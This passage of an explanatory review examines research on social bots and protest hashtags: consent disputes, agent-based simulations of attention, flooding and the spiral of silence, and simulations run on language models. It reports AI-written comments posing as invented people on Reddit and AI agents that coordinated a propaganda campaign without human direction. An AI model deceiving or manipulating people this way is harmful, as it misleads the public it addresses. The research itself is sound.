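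Even so, the method suits the question about hashtags. Researchers could randomly assign some clusters of users to see promoted posts containing hashtag B and record everything that all participants post. The upstream accounts would be people who post mainly in hashtag A. If they received fewer reposts when more of their audience was assigned to see B, that would be evidence of displacement, including shifts in attention that counts of original posts would miss. The promotion would have to be small enough to keep B off the trending list, where the control group would also see it. Labelled advertisements would also provide little evidence about bots that people mistake for neighbours or fellow activists.

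### Consent and deception

The main ethical objection to experiments with bots is that they deceive people. An ethics board at Indiana University approved Mønsted and colleagues' experiment, but the bots posed as people, and the paper does not describe asking the followers for consent or telling them afterwards. The messages were mostly harmless, but promoting a hashtag about flu vaccination was an attempt to change people's health behaviour without their knowledge, and the Banksy rumour may have misled some of them.

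Murthy and colleagues were more restrictive. They objected to experiments that trick users, and rejected bots that run on hijacked accounts as unethical and against Twitter's rules. Their volunteers knew they were taking part, and a researcher monitored every account and could shut it down. These limits probably contributed to the lack of any effect. The researchers suggested that "the most effective bots may be the ones we cannot study".

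Language models have intensified the dispute because they let one team write many personal replies. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Other comments used personal traits that a model had inferred from the recipient's earlier posts.

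The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unworkable and that the risk of AI persuasion justified breaking the rule. The moderators replied that people had not come to the forum to be experimented on, and they complained to the university. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

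The researchers' practical argument has some merit, since people who know that a particular comment is automated may respond differently. But researchers could disclose part of the design by recruiting people who agree to follow a set of accounts for a month, knowing that some are automated but not which ones. They could then randomly assign how many bots each person follows and which hashtag those bots promote, which would also remove the selection problem in Mønsted and colleagues' experiment.

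Participants who expect bots may be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the estimates could be too low. Their consent would also not cover the other people who use the hashtag. If researchers flooded a real protest hashtag to see whether people left, they could hide a warning about police from someone who needed it, as spam did in Mexico City. A closed test platform with consenting users is a more defensible setting for that kind of flooding, although people there have less reason to care whether they can find each other.

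## Simulations of bots competing for attention

Simulations let researchers repeatedly flood the same protest hashtag with bot posts without misleading anyone. Most use an agent-based model, in which artificial users, called agents, follow written rules and are linked in a network. Researchers run the model with and without bots, and the difference between the two runs is the bots' effect on the agents. A simulation can show that a mechanism would work if people followed the same rules, and how many bots it would take, but only data can show whether people follow them.

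### Messages competing for space in a feed

*Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (Weng, Flammini and colleagues, 2012) models the spread of memes, which are units of content that people copy, such as hashtags. The model has no bots. Each agent has a feed of recent messages from the accounts it follows and a memory of its own recent posts. At each step, one agent either posts a new meme or looks through its feed and reposts a few messages it notices, sometimes returning to a subject from its memory instead. Messages expire after a while. The team changed how long agents kept them to make competition for attention stronger or weaker, according to *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012).

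In the simulation, a few memes went viral and most did not, as on Twitter, although no meme was better than any other. Limited attention and the structure of the network were enough to produce this pattern. Documented campaigns can therefore make bots seem more influential than they are, because journalists mostly write about hashtags that trended. If bots push 100 hashtags and two take off, the bots seem to have caused it, even if two would have taken off anyway.

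The model also shows how bots could cause displacement without persuading anyone. Suppose a feed holds 15 messages, 12 in hashtag A and 3 in hashtag B, and the user reposts one at random. If bots add five messages in B and the five oldest messages, four in A and one in B, drop out, the chance that the user reposts something in A falls from 80% to 53%.

This result depends on the fixed size of the feed and the fixed number of reposts. If the user instead read all 20 messages and reposted each with a 5% chance, the expected number of reposts in A would stay at 0.6, while B's would rise from 0.15 to 0.4. The bots would have added human posts in B without displacing any from A.

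Twitter data support part of the assumption. Weng and colleagues treated each hashtag as a meme and found that the range of hashtags a typical user posted about stayed nearly constant, however many subjects people were discussing across Twitter. A person who takes up one hashtag would then tend to drop another. But people's total posting is not fixed. The users in Babutsidze and Vincileoni's study posted roughly three times as many tweets as usual in the month they contacted a troll account.

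Two related models concern how long attention lasts. *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena* could match the growth of memes only when its agents remembered them for varying lengths of time. A user who remembers hashtag A may return to it once a flood has passed. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* treats topics as species competing for one resource. Its data show that topics now rise and fall faster and that attention moves between them more often. An analyst who used the slow decline of an old hashtag as the baseline for a recent one could therefore blame bots for a change that affected all topics.

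### Infiltration, flooding and deceptive content

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, extended Weng and colleagues' model to include inauthentic accounts, which can be bots or people. They took a network of 10,006 real Twitter accounts from June 2017, in which each account follows about 180 others, and added about 500 bots. At each step, an agent either posts a new message or reposts one of the 15 most recent in its feed, with equal probability. The chance that it picks message m is

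P(m) = a_m e_m r_m / Σ a_j e_j r_j

Here a is the message's appeal, e is how many times the accounts the agent follows have shared it, r is its recency, and the sum runs over the whole feed. Bots can gain followers (infiltration), share a message many times (flooding) or make it more appealing (deception). If a feed holds 14 ordinary messages and one bot message, all equally appealing and recent and each shared once, the bot message has a 1 in 15 chance of being the one reposted. If the bot has shared its message 64 times, the chance rises to 64/78, or 82%.

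The outcome is the average quality of the messages in people's feeds, relative to a run without bots. Bot messages have zero quality, and agents can't see quality when they choose messages. Relative quality is therefore roughly the share of messages that did not come from bots, so a value of 50% means that bots wrote about half of what people see.

| Tactics | Chance that a given user follows a given bot | Relative quality |
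|---|---|---|
| Infiltration only | 10% | Below 50% |
| 64-fold flooding | 1% | Below 70% |
| Maximum appeal | 1% | About 70% |
| Flooding and maximum appeal | 1% | Below 70% |
| Infiltration with either flooding or maximum appeal | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 10% | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that bots can do great damage "by inducing only a small fraction of the community into following them". The fraction is small for each bot, but the simulation has 500 bots. If each user has a 10% chance of following each bot, the average user follows about 50 bots alongside 180 real accounts, and each bot has about 1,000 followers. Even with a 1% chance, more than 99% of users follow at least one bot. By comparison, the accounts in Clemson's reply network averaged about 24 followers. The result depends on people following bots in large numbers, which would not happen in many real campaigns.

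The flooding rule is also doubtful. It assumes that sharing a message repeatedly makes it look more popular, but in the Japanese data on repeated reposts, repetition seemed to bring in few new people. Truong and colleagues also assume simple contagion, and the Danish experiment with 39 bots gave inconclusive evidence against it.

In the model, bots that targeted the users with the most followers did less damage than bots that gained followers at random, because their messages were concentrated in a few feeds and did not reach most users. In the Catalan referendum data, bots directed their activity at the best-connected humans. If the model is right, this was not the best way to reach the whole discussion.

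An earlier version of the work, *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), bears more directly on fragmentation. It used artificial networks and measured the diversity of the memes that humans spread. Diversity dropped sharply once humans followed more than about 1% of the bots, so bots in this model concentrate a discussion instead of breaking it up.

Neither version has been tested on people moving between hashtags. Lou and colleagues compared their model with data on news articles. An earlier paper from the group had argued that information overload and short attention could explain why false and true stories were about equally popular, but the researchers found an error and retracted it. The model could not reproduce the pattern without bots but could with a few, which Lou and colleagues took as a sign that manipulation is a sufficient explanation.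 But raising the appeal of low-quality messages in the model could also make them more popular, so a good fit doesn't show which cause was at work. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the published model also leaves out search, personalisation and recommendations from outside a user's network. Strangers often find a hashtag through search or the trending list, so the model omits the main routes by which bots could move them.

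### Tipping the visible majority

According to the "spiral of silence" theory, people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes the minority look even smaller. *Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) simulates this in an agent-based model, with rules based on evidence about how individuals behave. The agents usually reached a visible consensus, and the most central agent's opinion prevailed 60 to 70% of the time. In a highly polarised discussion, bots that made up 2 to 4% of participants could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases.

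A simplified example shows how so few bots could matter. Suppose 480 people support a protest, 480 oppose it and 40 bots support it, so 52% of visible opinions are supportive. Each person sees 25 of these opinions at random and stays silent if most of them oppose their own. About 58% of opponents fall silent, compared with 42% of supporters, and the supportive share rises to 61%. In the next round it rises to almost 90%, although nobody has changed their mind.

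The example depends on the two sides starting out equal. If 60% of the people oppose the protest, the same 40 bots raise the supportive share only to 42%, and it falls to about 22% by the next round. The 2 to 4% figure therefore applies to evenly divided discussions in which people respond strongly to the apparent majority.

In a 2019 interview with Freie Universität Berlin, the communication researcher Ulrike Klinger said that "recent studies" had shown that a 2 to 4% share of bots is enough to change a discussion's climate. Klinger was probably referring to the model by Ross and colleagues, but a reader would take the figure as a measurement of real discussions. It comes from simulated networks, and they did not test it on a hashtag.

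The model contains only one discussion, so the mechanism also removes people without moving them to another. On Twitter, silenced users could start a hashtag where they felt they were in the majority, and the discussion would fragment. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) later examined the theory in networks made up of communities, where someone can belong to the local majority and the overall minority at once.

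### Why a weaker bot might reach more people

In Truong and colleagues' model, bots with more followers do more damage. Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, found the opposite. Their model places 144 agents in a ring, links each to its 12 nearest neighbours and adds one bot. Each agent holds three beliefs, each with three possible values. At each step, an agent or the bot sends a belief to a contact, who adopts it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs the two have in common. Two agents who share one belief out of three have a 33% chance of influencing each other, and two who share none have no chance.

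The bot never changes its beliefs. One of them is a value that no agent holds at the start, so its spread is easy to trace. The researchers varied the share of agents connected to the bot and the bot's share of all messages, each from 5% to 95%, and ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times.

When the bot sent 15% of the messages, connecting it to 95% of agents instead of 5% raised adoption among its direct contacts from 5% to 73%, but reduced it among everyone else from 79% to 4%. These figures seem to be shares of the whole population, which would mean total adoption fell from 84% to 77%. A regression across all runs implies that adoption was about 21 percentage points lower with the most active bot than with the least active one.

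This happens because an active bot quickly makes its contacts resemble itself, and their friends then have too little in common with them to listen. A quieter bot changes its contacts slowly, so they can still pass its belief on. The result held when agents sent messages to all their contacts at once and when the researchers rewired the network to make it less clustered.

But even a "weak" bot that sends 5% of all messages is as active as about 7.6 average agents. The bot is also the only participant that never changes its position, and the simulation runs until no further change is possible. A protest hashtag may last only two weeks, and over that time an active bot could still be ahead.

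Keijzer and Mäs's model assumes displacement. If one of the beliefs is which hashtag to use for a protest, an agent who adopts the bot's hashtag must drop the old one, whereas a real user can put both in the same post. They built the model to explain why earlier studies had found that bots reach few humans directly while their content spreads widely, and they did not fit it to hashtag data. Whether their prediction or Truong and colleagues' is right depends on whether people stop listening to friends who begin to repeat a bot's message. Researchers could test this by comparing how often users repost a friend before and after the friend takes up a hashtag that bots are pushing.

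### Removing the bots from real networks

Other researchers start with a real network and calculate what would happen without the bots. Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, a paper they later extended with newer data, did this for opinions. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, and every post a user sees pulls their opinion towards the one it expresses. Some "stubborn" users, including bots, never change. Everyone else eventually settles at

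θ_i = Σ λ_j θ_j / Σ λ_j

where θ_j is the opinion of an account that user i follows, λ_j is how often it posts, and the sums run over all the accounts that i follows. If someone follows three people with an opinion of 0.4 who post 10 times each, their own opinion settles at 0.4. If they also follow a bot with an opinion of 1 that posts 30 times, it settles at 0.7.

The researchers used a neural network to estimate users' opinions from the text of their tweets, and classed users near either extreme as stubborn. They then calculated the average opinion of the other users with and without bots.

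In the data on the 2016 US election, where 1 means support for Trump, the average opinion was 0.58 without bots and 0.43 with them, though there were only 396 bots among 77,563 users. More bots supported Trump than opposed him, but those opposing him posted more often. In tweets about Brexit from September 2018 to January 2019, more than two years after the referendum, bots made up 5.6% of users and had almost no effect. In the French Yellow Vest discussion, they made up 12% of users and shifted opinion strongly towards the protesters.

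The main assumption is that people who are not stubborn have no lasting opinions of their own. Their final opinions depend entirely on whom they follow and how often those accounts post, so a very active bot has great influence by definition. When Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues gave every user in the American data the same posting rate, the average opinion was 0.23 without bots and 0.25 with them. This change alone lowered the average without bots by 0.35, more than twice the effect the researchers had attributed to the bots.

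The model's opinions correlated with those estimated from tweets, at 0.43 for the American data and 0.78 for the other two datasets. This supports the model, but homophily alone could also produce the correlation, because people follow accounts they agree with. The model was not checked against movement between hashtags.

Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017) give a more widely applicable figure in *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*. They simulated how content spreads and found bots involved in 54.59% of information flows, which they defined as transfers of information from one user to another. They concluded that removing bots could seriously affect how information spreads, but they gave the figure in their introduction and did not describe the simulation.

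The number is less surprising given the accounts they studied. Four students labelled 3,535 accounts, chosen from four levels of popularity, and classed 43% as bots. If information flowed between these accounts at random, 68% of flows would have a bot on at least one end. The actual share may be lower because bots mostly reposted bots and humans mostly reposted humans. The bots also included accounts that large news organisations such as CNN partly automate, so removing them would remove a good deal of news.

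Bots can also take part in a flow without causing it. Suppose 100 people learn of a hashtag, 55 of them through a bot's repost. If 40 of those 55 also follow a person who reposted the same message within the hour, they would have learned of it anyway, so the bots caused only 15 of the 55 flows. Without the bot's post, those 15 people might have read about another hashtag instead. A simulation that removes bots can estimate such effects only if it lets messages travel by other routes and fills the gaps in people's feeds. A flow from a human to a bot also counts as involving a bot, although no human learns anything from it.

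### Agents that run on language models

Since about 2023, researchers have also built simulations in which a language model plays each user, reads a feed and decides what to post. These agents can write arguments and invent hashtags, which a formula for reposting cannot do. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a study, accepted for The Web Conference 2026, in which AI agents organised a campaign on a simulated platform without human direction. The agents adopted hashtags faster and kept using them longer when the researchers gave the campaign more structure. Agents that only knew which others shared their goal coordinated almost as well as agents that deliberated and voted together.

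This is good evidence that AI agents can coordinate, but weak evidence about how people would respond, because language models also played the ordinary users. Any result about influence in such a simulation depends on the assumption that a language model told to act as a person reacts to a campaign as that person would.

Comparisons with human behaviour give reasons to doubt these simulations. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* found that agents tended to converge on scientifically accurate views, even when playing people who would resist them. Opinions fragmented only after the researchers told the agents to favour information that confirmed their existing beliefs, so whether such a simulation shows fragmentation can depend on the agents' instructions. In *OASIS*, a simulator that can run up to a million agents, agents tended to add more dislikes to a comment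 that began with one, while people in an earlier experiment on a real site had tended to correct the initial dislike. Agents that follow the crowd more readily than people do would exaggerate the effect of bots that inflate a hashtag's count. Both studies used models that are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed this literature in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that many studies judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour seemed believable. That may be enough for training, where people mainly need a realistic setting. For example, Oliveri, Dey and Gadek (2025), in *Simulating Online Behaviours and Threat Patterns for Training against Influence Operations*, build simulated networks in which staff can practise responding to campaigns. But estimating how many people would leave a hashtag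 requires agents that leave at the same rate as people.

Famous cases are poor tests of whether simulated agents behave like people, because a language model may have learned from its training text that the #YaMeCanse protesters moved to #YaMeCanse2. The Turkish fake trends are a better test. Researchers could place obscure hashtags on a simulated trending list and compare the response with the roughly 130% increase in tweets that Schlessinger and colleagues estimated. If the agents' posts rose tenfold, or did not rise at all, the agents' movements between hashtags would be weak evidence of how people move between them.
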